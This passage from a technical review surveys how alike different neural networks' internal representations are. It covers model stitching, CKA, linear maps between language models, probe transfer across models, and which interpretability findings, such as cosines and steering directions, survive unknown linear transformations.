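| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

First-layer features were interchangeable regardless of the training data. At the fifth layer, swapping in features from a network trained on the same data lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with 22 points for a network trained on different data.

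Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, applied the test much more widely. They defined the stitching penalty as the error of the combined network minus that of A. A negative penalty means that A's upper layers give a lower error with B's lower layers than with A's own.

Stitching together pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random seeds gave a penalty of at most 3 points at any layer, for several architectures including a vision transformer. Networks trained on separate sets of images gave a similar result. On ImageNet, stitching networks whose representations had been learned without labels into a network trained with labels gave a penalty of at most 5 points, although the training objectives were very different.

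Bansal and colleagues tested whether the stitching layer could learn the task by itself, which would make these results meaningless. When they took the lower layers from an untrained network, the penalty was high, especially when they cut near the output, so the stitching layer couldn't learn the task alone.

In one comparison of networks trained with and without labels, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. The two measures can differ this much because a stitching layer can undo any stretching and discard whatever the upper layers don't need. For example, appending a thousand random coordinates to a representation would lower CKA, but a stitching layer could drop them.

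The penalty also depends on which network supplies the lower layers. Lower layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. Lower layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but the reverse swap didn't improve the wide network. A stronger model may therefore hold what a weaker model uses, in a form that a linear map can extract, even if the weaker model doesn't hold what the stronger one uses.

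The networks in each of these pairs had the same architecture, apart from differences in width. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) cites work on different architectures by McNeely-White and colleagues, who linearly aligned the final layers of separately trained image classifiers with little loss of accuracy. Their 2020 paper compared Inception and ResNet, which have quite different designs.

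### What does a successful stitch show?

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that stitching the lower layers of one small ResNet (the sender) to the upper layers of another (the receiver) reached high accuracy even when the sender was cut at a much later layer than the receiver. This was surprising because late layers normally hold very different features from early ones. They suggested that the stitching layer produced activations that differed from the receiver's usual ones but led to the same answers.

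Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this idea with networks known to use different information. They gave handwritten digits coloured backgrounds, then trained one network on images in which only the digit's shape predicted the label and another on images in which only the colour did. They trained and tested the stitching layer on images where shape and colour agreed. At every layer they tried, connecting the colour network's lower layers to the shape network's upper layers gave higher accuracy than the shape network had on its own.

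The lower layers of the colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour, which contain no shapes, and stitched it into a receiver trained on greyscale digits. The combined network sorted the patches into the ten classes with 100% accuracy, compared with the receiver's 99% on digits.

They also replaced the sending network with synthetic data. They drew one random vector for each class, made many noisy copies of it and fed these through a stitching layer into an ImageNet classifier. Accuracy was 4% to 5% at the two earliest cuts, 97% at the third and 100% at all later ones. In another test, they stitched a standard ImageNet network into one that recognised ten birds from their songs, using images from ten ImageNet classes, each paired with a bird. With the stitch just before the final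 classifier, the combined network assigned 88% of the images to the correct bird, compared with the birdsong network's 78% accuracy on its own task.

Smith and colleagues attribute these results to clustering, and linear algebra shows why clusters are enough. Suppose the sender's activations for ten classes form tight clusters around linearly independent vectors m₁, …, m₁₀, and let t₁, …, t₁₀ be vectors the receiver assigns to the same classes. Because the vectors mₖ are linearly independent, some matrix M satisfies Mmₖ = tₖ for every k, whatever the clusters stand for. Accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues added more noise to the random clusters, as expected if clustering explains the results.

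Stitching can still fail. A network trained on ImageNet pictures with altered textures, which force it to rely on shape, reached at most 49% accuracy when stitched into a standard ImageNet network with an accuracy of 76%. The most extreme successes come from a modified test in which the stitching layer learned a different task from the receiver's. But the experiment with matching shapes and colours follows the original procedure, and it shows that a low penalty doesn't establish that two networks use the same information.

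### Matching activations instead of answers

Balogh and Jelasity (2025), in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, trace the problem to the way the stitching layer learns. Let h(x) be the sender's activations, k(x) the receiver's own activations at the cut, and u the receiver's upper layers. The stitching layer T can minimise either of two quantities, averaged over inputs x with labels y:

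task loss matching: loss(u(T(h(x))), y)

direct matching: ‖T(h(x)) − k(x)‖

Direct matching needs no labels. It is essentially the regression described earlier, with one matrix for all positions in the image.

Balogh and Jelasity compared direct matching with task loss matching on ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, training ten copies of each. When a network is stitched to itself, every layer should be most similar to itself. This was always true with direct matching, but with task loss matching it was true only 64% of the time in the ResNets and 24% in the transformers. Between different copies of the ResNet, direct matching identified the corresponding layer 92.5% of the time, compared with 35% for task loss matching and 96% for linear CKA. Between different copies of the transformer, direct matching identified it 25% of the time and linear CKA 35%, when guessing would give about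 8%.

They also trained detectors to distinguish a layer's normal activations from abnormal ones. When they used task loss to stitch the last block of a ResNet into the first block of the same network, the network kept its full accuracy, but the detector perfectly separated the stitched activations from normal ones. The stitching layer was producing activations that led to the right answers but that no ordinary image would cause.

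Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) point out in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* that direct matching has the opposite fault, because it counts errors in directions that the later layers ignore. If the receiver's layer contained a thousand random coordinates that had no effect on its output, no map could predict them, and the error would be large.

Athanasiadis and colleagues propose a different check. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's representation of it almost exactly matches its representation of the image. They train the stitching layer on these synthetic images, using the receiver's responses to them as the target, and test it on real images. If the sender uses colour and the receiver uses shape, a synthetic image may have the right colour but no recognisable shape. The receiver then responds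 to it differently from the original, and the stitching layer learns the wrong correspondence. With this method, networks that rely on different cues no longer appeared similar. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes) were also less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching work had suggested.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that scores such as CKA, which compare similarities between inputs, can bound the error after stitching. But a small stitching error doesn't guarantee a high score, because the error can be small even when the spaces have little in common, as with the random clusters.

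### Reading one language model through another's output layer

Gorbett and Jana directly matched language models by using ridge regression to fit an affine map from one model's final hidden states to another's, on 4,000 training texts. They then fed the mapped vectors into the second model's frozen output layer, which turned them into tokens without using that model's other layers.

The models often split text into different tokens, so Gorbett and Jana paired each token of the target model with the source model's token that ends at the same character or, if there is none, with the next one to end after it.

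They first tested the combined models on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The table leaves out pairs involving the tiny Gemma3-270M, which scored 22% on its own, no better than guessing among four options.

| Source | Target | Source alone | Target alone | Source with target's output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | 70% | 58% | 68% |
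| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | 70% | 42% | 69% |
| Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | 58% | 42% | 58% |
| Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 70% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | 42% | 58% | 36% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 70% | 28% |

The combined model scored about the same as the source when the source was the stronger of the two, and 6 to 14 points lower when the source was the weaker. Each score is based on only 100 questions and has a standard error of about 5 points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. A repeat of the Llama-to-Qwen test for another experiment gave 58% instead of 48%.

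Writing an answer requires many more directions of the space to match than choosing among four letters, which requires only a few, and small errors can accumulate from one token to the next. Gorbett and Jana tested models combined in pairs on everyday instructions, with two language models grading the responses from 1 to 10. Eleven pairs produced coherent text and scored between 3.9 and 4.7, while large models on their own scored between 6.5 and 7.1. The other pairs they list scored below 2. Human raters agreed with the ranking, giving the better combined models 3.0 out of 5 and the large single models 4.5.

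Pairs whose tokenizers split text the same way did much better. Among 23 pairs of larger models, the share of tokens that matched exactly correlated at 0.90 with text quality. This would make sense if the tokens a model predicts determine its last latent space, as in the identifiability theorem, and it fits Marconato and colleagues' conjecture about shared tokens. But different tokenizers also divide the same text into different prediction steps. If the source has just processed "walk" and is about to add "ing", a target that has "walking" as a single token has no equivalent next step. The experiment can't separate this mismatch from a disagreement between the latent spaces.

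Tokenizer differences don't fully explain the scores, either. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B split text identically, but mapping the smaller model into the larger one scored 1.8. Mapping Mistral-Nemo into Qwen2.5-14B scored 4.1 and the reverse scored 1.9, even though their tokenizer overlap is the same in both directions.

Gorbett and Jana also fitted maps between earlier layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Maps fitted a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network gave 0% accuracy on MMLU in both directions. Only maps between the last one or two layers worked, so they concluded that linear agreement is limited to the output end. The experiment doesn't establish this because, as they describe it, the mapped vectors go to the target's output layer, which normally receives vectors that have passed through all the other layers. Even the target's own middle-layer vectors might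 score close to 0% there, and they report no such control. Feeding the mapped vectors into the target's next layer, as in stitching, would be a fairer test.

Gorbett and Jana cite a 2025 paper in which Chen, Merullo and colleagues used linear maps between hidden states to transfer features between language models of different sizes. Their aim was to save computation.

### Moving a probe to another model

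Gorbett and Jana tested how well linear probes transfer between models. They trained a linear classifier on one model's embeddings, fitted an affine map from a second model's embeddings to the first's, and applied the classifier to the mapped vectors. By the rule for moving probes given earlier, this is equivalent to using a linear probe on the second model without training it there.

The experiments used five text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and fitted each map on the task's own training texts. On DBpedia, which has 14 topics, the transferred classifiers lost at most 0.3 points of accuracy. They lost at most 1 point on news topics (AG News), 0.6 to 2.7 points on sentiment (SST-2) and 0.4 to 5.8 points on question types (TREC).

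The losses were sometimes larger on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy fell from 65% to 57% for one pair. It apparently fell from 88% to 61% for another, but the paper also gives a baseline of 59% for the same target model, so the reported drop may be a mistake.

These tests cover only a small part of each space. A linear classifier with K classes depends on at most K − 1 directions (13 for DBpedia, three for AG News and one for SST-2), so two models could pass even if their representations differed in all other directions.

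Gorbett and Jana also tested whether the map preserves a classifier's confidence. They used an energy score, −log Σ exp(logit), to distinguish texts like those the classifier was trained on from other texts, and measured its success by AUROC, the probability that the score correctly ranks a random pair with one text of each kind. On DBpedia, mapping changed the AUROC by less than 0.01. On TREC, the AUROC rose by up to 0.31 for some model pairs and fell by up to 0.16 for others. But the baseline for the same target model was 0.74 in one comparison and 0.95 in another, so we can learn little about the map from the TREC figures.

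A researcher who wants to reuse many probes would prefer to fit one map on general text. Gorbett and Jana tried this with Wikipedia and film reviews, and then added 128 examples from the task. The ranges below cover three pairs of models.

| Dataset | Target's own embeddings | Map from unrelated text | With 128 task examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 92–93% | 71–86% | 88–89% |
| DBpedia | 99% | 54–80% | 94–97% |
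| TREC | 95–97% | 58–66% | 81–87% |

They conclude that the relationship between two models' spaces is largely independent of the task, but the losses on DBpedia and TREC suggest otherwise. If one affine map related the spaces everywhere, we could fit it on any texts that varied in every direction. Either the best map differs between kinds of text, as it does between regions of a word-vector space, or the unrelated texts hardly varied in the directions the classifiers used. In either case, it is safer to fit the map on texts similar to those the probe will be used on.

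### Models trained in different languages

Models trained on different languages may have no training text in common. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares five models of about a billion parameters that different groups built for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. The CKA between their last layers ranged from 0.61 to 0.84 on matched texts, compared with about 0.18 on texts that didn't match. The English and Portuguese models scored highest. The English and Chinese models both belong to the Pythia line but scored only 0.70, so a shared design did not guarantee the closest agreement. In a separate family of small models covering nine languages, agreement rose steadily as the training data increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes per language.

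*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) tests a map between models, which CKA does not. The researchers fitted an orthogonal map from the embeddings of a model trained only on French to GPT-2's, using 194 pairs of French and English words. On 48 pairs not used in the fit, the nearest English vector was the correct translation 69% of the time, give or take about 9 points. The control, an English model with the same architecture as the French one, scored 25%. It had trained on 71 times as many tokens as the French model but had failed to learn English grammar. The researchers conclude that agreement depends on what a model has learned and not on how long it has trained, but one failed model is weak evidence for a general rule.

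Neither result shows that the models agree in detail. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, tested this directly on 16 language models, including GPT-2 variants and more recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. For each model, they computed the distance between every pair of sentences in a sample of web text, then ranked the distances and correlated the ranks across models. The average correlation was about 0.53. It fell to about 0.31 when they kept only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's nearest 20% in at least one of the models, and to about 0.10 when they kept only the nearest 0.5%.

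Some of this drop comes from how the pairs were selected. A pair that is close in one model can qualify even if it is far apart in the other, and such pairs lower the correlation. But Wu and Khosla found the same pattern when they gave close pairs more weight without a sharp cut-off. So the models seem to agree much more on which sentences are very different than on which are most alike.

They also compared sentences that share some linguistic property. Among sentences with the same meaning but different wording, the correlation was 0.50, about the same as the 0.48 for a varied sample. It was only 0.33 for sentences with the same grammatical form but different words and meanings. Fitted linear maps also did worst on these sentences. A probe for a fine distinction between similar sentences will therefore probably transfer less well than the overall scores suggest.

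### Coordinates from shared reference inputs

In 2023, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues introduced relative representations, which don't require training a stitching layer. They replace each input's vector with a list of the cosines of the angles between it and the vectors of shared reference inputs, called anchors. If the two models produce similar lists, a classifier trained on one model's lists also works on the other's without further training, which Maiorca calls zero-shot stitching.

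The method is closer to a fitted linear map than it may appear. Let u₁ be an input's vector in the first model, rescaled to length 1, and let the rows of A₁ be the anchors' vectors, also rescaled. The list of cosines is r = A₁u₁, which is a linear function of u₁. If the second model gives the same list and its anchors span its space, we can recover its vector from r:

u₂ = A₂⁺r = A₂⁺A₁u₁

A₂⁺, the pseudoinverse of A₂, gives the least-squares solution. Apart from the rescaling, the result is a linear map computed from the anchors, which serve as paired inputs.

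The two lists match only when the models differ by little more than a rotation and a uniform scaling, whereas a regression map can also correct for stretching that differs by direction.

Maiorca's thesis also includes a method called ASIF, which uses captioned images as anchors to connect a model trained only on images with one trained only on text. ASIF uses the image model to measure how similar a new picture is to each anchor image, and the text model to measure how similar a new sentence is to each caption. It then matches the two lists of similarities. Each model can have any architecture and dimension, because the length of the list depends only on the number of anchors.

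All of these methods need inputs that match across the two models. Nelson and colleagues tried to do without matching inputs by matching independent components instead, but they recovered only part of the rotation, even between closely related models. In 2025, Jha and colleagues trained a system that translates between text-embedding models without any paired texts. Their translator is a nonlinear network, so its success is evidence of shared structure but doesn't show that a linear map would be enough.

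### The role of the training objective

Two models may be similar on one collection of images and dissimilar on another. To study how often this happens, Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, computed the linear CKA between every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets. They then used a correlation to measure whether the pairs that were most similar on one dataset were also most similar on another.

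For example, suppose three pairs of models have similarity scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 on photographs of animals, and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.35 on satellite images. The correlation between the two sets of scores is above 0.99, although every score is lower on the satellite images. The correlation measures how consistent the comparisons are across datasets, so it can be high even when the models are dissimilar.

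In one study, the training objective had the most effect on how consistent the similarities between models' representations were across datasets, while architecture and size had little effect. Similarities were more consistent between models trained without labels than between classifiers or between models trained to match images with captions. The trend was the same for measures that emphasise close neighbours and for those that emphasise the overall layout. However, the models' characteristics were correlated with one another, so the study can't fully isolate the effect of the objective.

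The identifiability theorem suggests a possible reason for the result on classifiers. When a classifier has too few labels to constrain every dimension of its embedding, the unconstrained dimensions could behave differently across datasets. This wouldn't explain the result on image-text models, which learn from a practically unlimited supply of captions.

The evidence is more mixed on the size of the agreement than on its consistency. Width affected both CKA and stitching in the experiments above, and small language models were poor sources. Using different training objectives lowered performance by at most 5 points in Bansal and colleagues' stitching tests, but those tests allow the models to differ in anything that doesn't affect the labels.

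### Why might unlike models agree?

One explanation for the agreement is that the models learn from similar data. Bansal and colleagues tested this by keeping the images the same and changing the labels. They trained one network only to tell animals from objects, and others on the usual ten classes with 10%, 50% or 100% of the labels replaced at random. They then stitched each into a normal network. The first half of the layers worked as well as the normal network's own, except when all the labels were random. How well the later layers worked depended on the labels. Early layers therefore seem to learn much of what they do from the images, as long as the labels carry some information.

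Models can agree even when their training data differ. The models trained on different languages learned from different texts, but those texts describe many of the same things. In Lenc and Vedaldi's experiment, networks trained on photographs of scenes and networks trained on photographs of objects had interchangeable first layers, probably because edges and colours are useful for both tasks.

Another explanation is that the task has few good solutions. As part of their Platonic representation hypothesis, Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that fewer representations are suitable for a model that must handle more tasks. They also suggested a third explanation, that networks share built-in biases toward certain solutions. A large network can fit its training data in a vast number of ways, but Bansal and colleagues found that the solutions reached by ordinary training could nearly always be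 stitched together. If training favours simple solutions, separate runs may well reach the same ones.

A preference for simplicity can also lead networks to learn the same unintended features. Smith and colleagues point out that networks often learn shortcuts, such as classifying by background colour when it happens to predict the label. Two models that learn the same shortcut will have similar representations, but if several shortcuts are equally simple, different models may learn different ones.

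*Contravariance Theory* formalizes the task-based explanation as theorems. Its name refers to the idea that harder tasks have a narrower range of solutions. The theory defines two kinds of agreement between two networks with similar arrangements of layers. A layer is weakly aligned if a one-to-one affine map turns the first network's activations, taken just before the nonlinearity, into the second's. It is strongly aligned if individual units match, up to reordering and rescaling.

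By the first theorem, if two adjacent layers are weakly aligned, every unit that the task uses in the lower layer has a match in the other network. The proof for ReLU networks relies on the bend that each unit creates where its input crosses zero. If a layer has two units with inputs z₁ and z₂, its output bends along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0. If the other network's units are rotated by 45 degrees, its output bends along the diagonals. An affine map can't remove or create a bend, so the next layers can't be weakly aligned unless the bends coincide.

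The theorem also gives a minimum for the share of units that match:

matched share ≥ m / d

Here d is the width of the layer, and m is the smallest number of units a network of this design can use and still solve the task to the required accuracy. If the task needs 80 units, the theorem guarantees that at least 80% of the units match in a layer of 100, but only 8% in a layer of 1,000.

Under a further theorem, if two minimal networks solve a sufficiently hard task and are weakly aligned at the last layer, they are weakly aligned at every earlier layer too. Yamins and Nayebi, who developed the theory, call this zippering. It would extend agreement at the output to the hidden layers, which Roeder and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover. The results also have approximate versions for networks that are only nearly aligned.

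The theorems rest on demanding assumptions. The networks must have no redundant units, which is rarely true in practice, and Theiss and colleagues' small XOR networks show how much hidden layers can differ when there are redundant units. The main results are for ReLU and its smooth relative softplus, and each relevant unit must have a nonlinear effect on the task. Because the theorems compare corresponding layers, they don't apply directly to a convolutional network and a transformer, or to models of very different depths.

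Yamins and Nayebi infer that convergence between networks is probably inevitable on hard tasks. Smith and colleagues' results on digits fit this theory in one respect, since classifying images by either shape or colour is an easy task with more than one solution. The theory is harder to reconcile with Kornblith and colleagues' finding that wider networks agreed more closely across seeds, because extra units weaken the theory's guarantee. A shortage of alternative solutions can't fully explain that agreement, so the training process probably contributes too.

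## Which findings about a representation survive an unknown linear map?

Suppose two networks' latent spaces agree up to a linear transformation, h′ = Ah, with an unknown matrix A. Some findings about the first network then also hold for the second, while others describe only the coordinates that one training run produced. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sorted the claims of interpretability research in this way. The hypothesis in their title is that a network represents a concept, such as gender or tense, as a direction in its latent space. They argue that this is a family of hypotheses, because a "direction" may be a difference between activations, a probe or a line through the origin, and A changes each by a different rule.

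### Probes, differences and subspaces

A linear probe gives the activation h the score w · h + b. In the second network, the probe w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw gives the same score, because

w′ · h′ = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = w · h

If the map also includes a shift, so that h′ = Ah + t, the constant becomes b′ = b − w′ · t. Every input keeps its score, so the probe's accuracy stays the same. But the new weights may be much larger, and researchers usually penalise large weights when training a probe. Yao and colleagues note that with this penalty, training gives matching probes in general only if A preserves lengths.

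Suppose an invertible linear map A, possibly with a constant shift, relates two networks' activations. The difference between two activations, h₂ − h₁, becomes A(h₂ − h₁), because the shift cancels. If one difference is twice another, it is still twice the other after the map, so parallel differences stay parallel. A k-dimensional subspace also remains k-dimensional. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which lies in a plane. The map sends that plane to a plane, though it can stretch the circle into an ellipse.

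The table follows Yao and colleagues' classification, with a row added for single units. "Rotation" includes reflection.

| Finding | Any invertible linear map | Rotation and uniform scaling | Rotation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some linear probe separates two classes with 95% accuracy | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Two difference vectors are parallel | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| A concept's activations span three dimensions | Survives | Survives | Survives |
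| One concept's subspace contains another's | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Two concepts are orthogonal, or have a cosine of 0.8 | Fails | Survives | Survives |
| Two inputs are nearest neighbours | Fails | Survives | Survives |
| The first principal component tracks sentiment | Fails | Survives | Survives |
| About ten dimensions carry most of the variance | Fails | Survives | Survives |
| A steering vector of length 5 is enough to change the answer | Fails | Fails | Survives |
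| Unit 7 responds to faces | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A linear map can change the number of "effective" dimensions, though this number is easy to mistake for an invariant. One common measure, the participation ratio, is (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal components. For the four inputs used earlier to compare CCA and CKA, it is 2 in the starred model and 1.29 in the primed model, even though both models make the same predictions and both representations have exactly 2 dimensions.

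Probes and differences are both stored as lists of numbers, so researchers often use a probe's weights as a steering vector. Yao and colleagues proved that in two or more dimensions no rule can convert probes into steering directions consistently under every A. For example, the probe (1, 0) reads the first coordinate. Any A that keeps the first coordinate leaves this probe unchanged, so a consistent rule would have to give a steering direction that A also leaves unchanged. But these matrices can shear and stretch the second coordinate arbitrarily, and no nonzero vector stays fixed under all of them. Converting a probe into a direction therefore requires choosing how to measure lengths and angles.

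That choice is hidden in a common experiment, which removes a direction v from the activations by projection:

h − v (v · h) / (v · v)

Here v is both the probe that measures how much to remove and the direction to subtract. In the cat-and-dog model, removing v = (0, 1) from the second image's embedding, (−1, 2), leaves (−1, 0), with logits of −1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". In the equivalent version of the model, the direction is (1, 1) and the embedding is (1, 2), so the projection leaves (−0.5, 0.5), with logits of −1 and 0.5. The probability of "cat" is now 27% in the first model and 18% in the second, although the two agreed on every input before the intervention. Replacing the fraction with (w · h) / (w · v), where w is a separately chosen probe, gives the same result in both models.

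### Findings that the predictions settle

At the last layer, a property shared by all models with the same predictions is really a property of the predictions. Marconato and colleagues worked out what this means for parallel vectors. The difference between the unembeddings of "easiest" and "easy" is β times the difference between those of "luckiest" and "lucky", within the part that affects the logits, exactly when

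log [p(easiest | x) / p(easy | x)] = β log [p(luckiest | x) / p(lucky | x)]

for every text x. With β = 1, any change of context that doubles the odds of "easiest" over "easy" must also double the odds of "luckiest" over "lucky". This is a strong claim about the model's behaviour, and one could test it without looking at a single vector.

They treat probes similarly. Let s be a text and q the question "Is the text written in English?". Suppose that appending the question changes the embedding by an affine map, f(s + q) = Bf(s) + c, at least in the directions that matter for the answer. The log-odds of "yes" over "no" are then

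(g(yes) − g(no)) · (Bf(s) + c) = w · f(s) + constant, where w = Bᵀ(g(yes) − g(no))

So a linear probe on the text alone recovers the answer the model would give if asked. Marconato and colleagues proved that if one model has this property, so does every model with the same predictions, including models of other dimensions. This holds when the property involves only the parts of the embeddings and unembeddings that affect the logits. The theorem explains why equivalent models must share such properties, but not why language models have them. It also requires equal predictions, and some of the student models in Nielsen and colleagues' bird experiment lost readable attributes even though their classification accuracy was almost the same.

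### Why cosine similarity is not fixed

The cosine of the angle between the embeddings of two inputs can differ between models that make identical predictions. In the three-label example, it was 0 in one model and −0.71 in another. This matters because researchers and search engines commonly use the cosine to measure how similar two inputs are in meaning. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus studied this problem in recommender systems simple enough to solve exactly (*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, 2024).

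Their data are a matrix X that records which items each user has consumed. The model computes user embeddings U = XW with a learned matrix W, holds item embeddings V, and predicts X by UVᵀ. Training minimises the squared prediction error plus one of two penalties:

λ‖WVᵀ‖² or λ(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²)

The penalty on WVᵀ depends only on the product, so multiplying any dimension of the user embeddings by 10 and dividing the same dimension of the item embeddings by 10 doesn't change the predictions or the penalty. It does change the cosines between items. In a model with as many dimensions as items, one rescaling of this kind gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0.

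Penalising U and V separately removes this freedom. If two numbers must multiply to 1, the penalty (the sum of their squares) is 100.01 for 10 and 0.1, but 2 for 1 and 1. The penalty therefore fixes the scale of each dimension and leaves only a rotation undetermined, which doesn't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues point out that the resulting cosines are unique but not necessarily the best measure of meaning. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, different reasonable scalings gave very different patterns of similarity between items.

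They tested only linear models, but they expect similar problems in deep networks because different layers often have different penalties. Two runs with the same training recipe may still have similar cosines because the recipe favours one scaling, in which case the cosines would depend on the recipe as well as the task.

The same ambiguity exists inside a transformer's attention heads. A head computes the inner product of a query vector q and a key vector k to decide how much one position in the text should draw on another. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves these scores unchanged. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory on long texts, discards keys according to their cosine similarity. Yao and colleagues show that it could discard different tokens in two networks that compute the same function. They propose a distance without this defect:

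d² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ E[qqᵀ] (k₁ − k₂)

where E is the average over queries. It equals the mean squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other. Rotary position encoding, a common way of telling the model where each token is, reduces the freedom to rotating and scaling separate pairs of coordinates, but this is still enough to change cosines.

Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in one particular set of weights are facts about that network. But they say anyone who wants to generalise from those angles has to check that they are stable across seeds.

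### Choosing a meaningful inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, tried to find an inner product that reflects meaning. They replace the ordinary inner product u · v with uᵀMv, where the matrix M determines how long vectors are and which are orthogonal. They hold that two concepts should be orthogonal if they can vary independently. For example, language and gender can vary independently, as in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", but a change from English to French and a change from English to Russian can't, because a word can't undergo both.

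To find M without listing thousands of concepts, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its language reveals nothing about its gender, and likewise for other independent concepts. This narrows M down to a family with one free positive number per dimension. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing these numbers and set them all to 1, which gives

M = Cov(g)⁻¹

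where Cov(g) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings over the vocabulary. They call the result a causal inner product.

This choice does remove the ambiguity. If an equivalent model multiplies all differences between unembeddings by C, the covariance becomes C Cov(g) Cᵀ, and

(Cu)ᵀ (C Cov(g) Cᵀ)⁻¹ (Cv) = uᵀ Cov(g)⁻¹ v

In the three-label example, subtracting the first label vector from the second and from the third gives two difference vectors. Their ordinary cosine is 0 in the starred model and 0.71 in the primed model, but their cosine under the causal inner product is 0.5 in both.

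In a two-dimensional model with three label vectors that don't lie on a line, dividing out their covariance (whitening) always turns the triangle they form into an equilateral one. Its angles are 60 degrees, so the cosine is 0.5 in all such models, equivalent or not, whatever they have learned.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, raise a related objection about real vocabularies. Whitening makes token vectors closer to orthogonal, and random directions in a large space are nearly orthogonal anyway, with a typical cosine of about 0.02 in 2,000 dimensions. They repeated tests from a later paper by Park and colleagues on hierarchies of concepts. Words for joy were roughly orthogonal to sadness, though one would expect them to point in opposite directions. Made-up categories, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", gave the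 same patterns as real ones, and so did an untrained, random unembedding matrix.

This weakens only part of Park and colleagues' evidence. They studied 27 concepts in the language model LLaMA-2 7B. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences between matched words, such as "king" and "queen", aligned with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. Whitening can't explain the better alignment, because it applies to the random pairs too. The near-orthogonality of unrelated concepts is much weaker evidence, since it would probably occur by default.

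Park and colleagues also multiplied concept directions by Cov(g)⁻¹ to turn them into steering vectors. Adding the male-to-female vector to the embedding of "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen" without affecting the odds of "King" over "king". At the last layer, adding a steering vector changes the log-odds between two words by exactly the intervention's strength times a causal inner product. The lack of side effects is therefore the near-orthogonality result in another form, not independent support for it. The method does supply the conversion from probes to directions, which an unknown A leaves undetermined. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same inner product to put embeddings and unembeddings in a common space.

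### When normalisation fixes the angles

Many current language models normalise the last vector before computing logits, so there may be less freedom to stretch the last layer than Roeder and colleagues' theorem suggests. The following argument is derived from their theorem, but they do not state it themselves.

RMSNorm divides a vector z of dimension M by its root mean square, ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. Before the gains, the vector is

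n(x) = √M z(x) / ‖z(x)‖

which has length √M for every input. The gains can be moved into the unembeddings without changing any logit, so n(x) can serve as the embedding in the theorem. If two such models make the same predictions and satisfy the diversity condition, then n′(x) = A n(x) for some invertible A. Since both vectors have the same length,

n(x)ᵀ (AᵀA − I) n(x) = 0 for every input x.

The symmetric matrix AᵀA − I has M(M + 1)/2 distinct unknown entries, and each input gives one linear equation for them. If M(M + 1)/2 of these equations are independent, the matrix must be zero. Then AᵀA = I, so A is orthogonal and the predictions determine the cosines.

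In two dimensions, preserving the lengths of two inputs does not guarantee that angles are preserved. The matrix that keeps (1, 0) and sends (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.8) preserves both lengths but changes the angle between the inputs. A third input at (0.71, 0.71) rules out this matrix, which would stretch that input from length 1 to 1.26. For M = 768, the argument requires 295,296 suitable inputs, far fewer than the number of texts a language model can process.

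The result holds for cosines computed before the gains are applied. Once the gains are included, the angles are ambiguous again, because different gains with compensating unembeddings give the same predictions. Dividing z(x) by its length also discards that length, so the predictions don't constrain it. Two equivalent models could therefore have vectors z that no linear map relates, even though the angles between vectors in one model match those in the other.

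A similar argument works for LayerNorm, which Pythia uses. This may help explain why a general linear map improved on a rigid one by only 13% for the two Pythia-160M runs, although those runs didn't make identical predictions. The argument is weaker when the predictions are only nearly equal. If a model's embeddings all point in similar directions, the equations are almost dependent, and small differences in predictions could allow considerable stretching. One can check this by fitting A to the normalised vectors of two models and testing whether it preserves lengths in new directions. Even where the predictions fix the cosines, those cosines needn't match human judgements of similarity.

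### Can the axes be recovered?

An orthogonal map still mixes coordinates, so fixing the angles doesn't identify any individual axis. Nelson and colleagues proved that independent component analysis (ICA) can do so under additional conditions. It works in two steps:

1. Whiten each space, so that every direction has variance 1 and different coordinates are uncorrelated. If h′ = Ah, the whitened spaces differ only by an orthogonal map, since any remaining stretch would change the variances.
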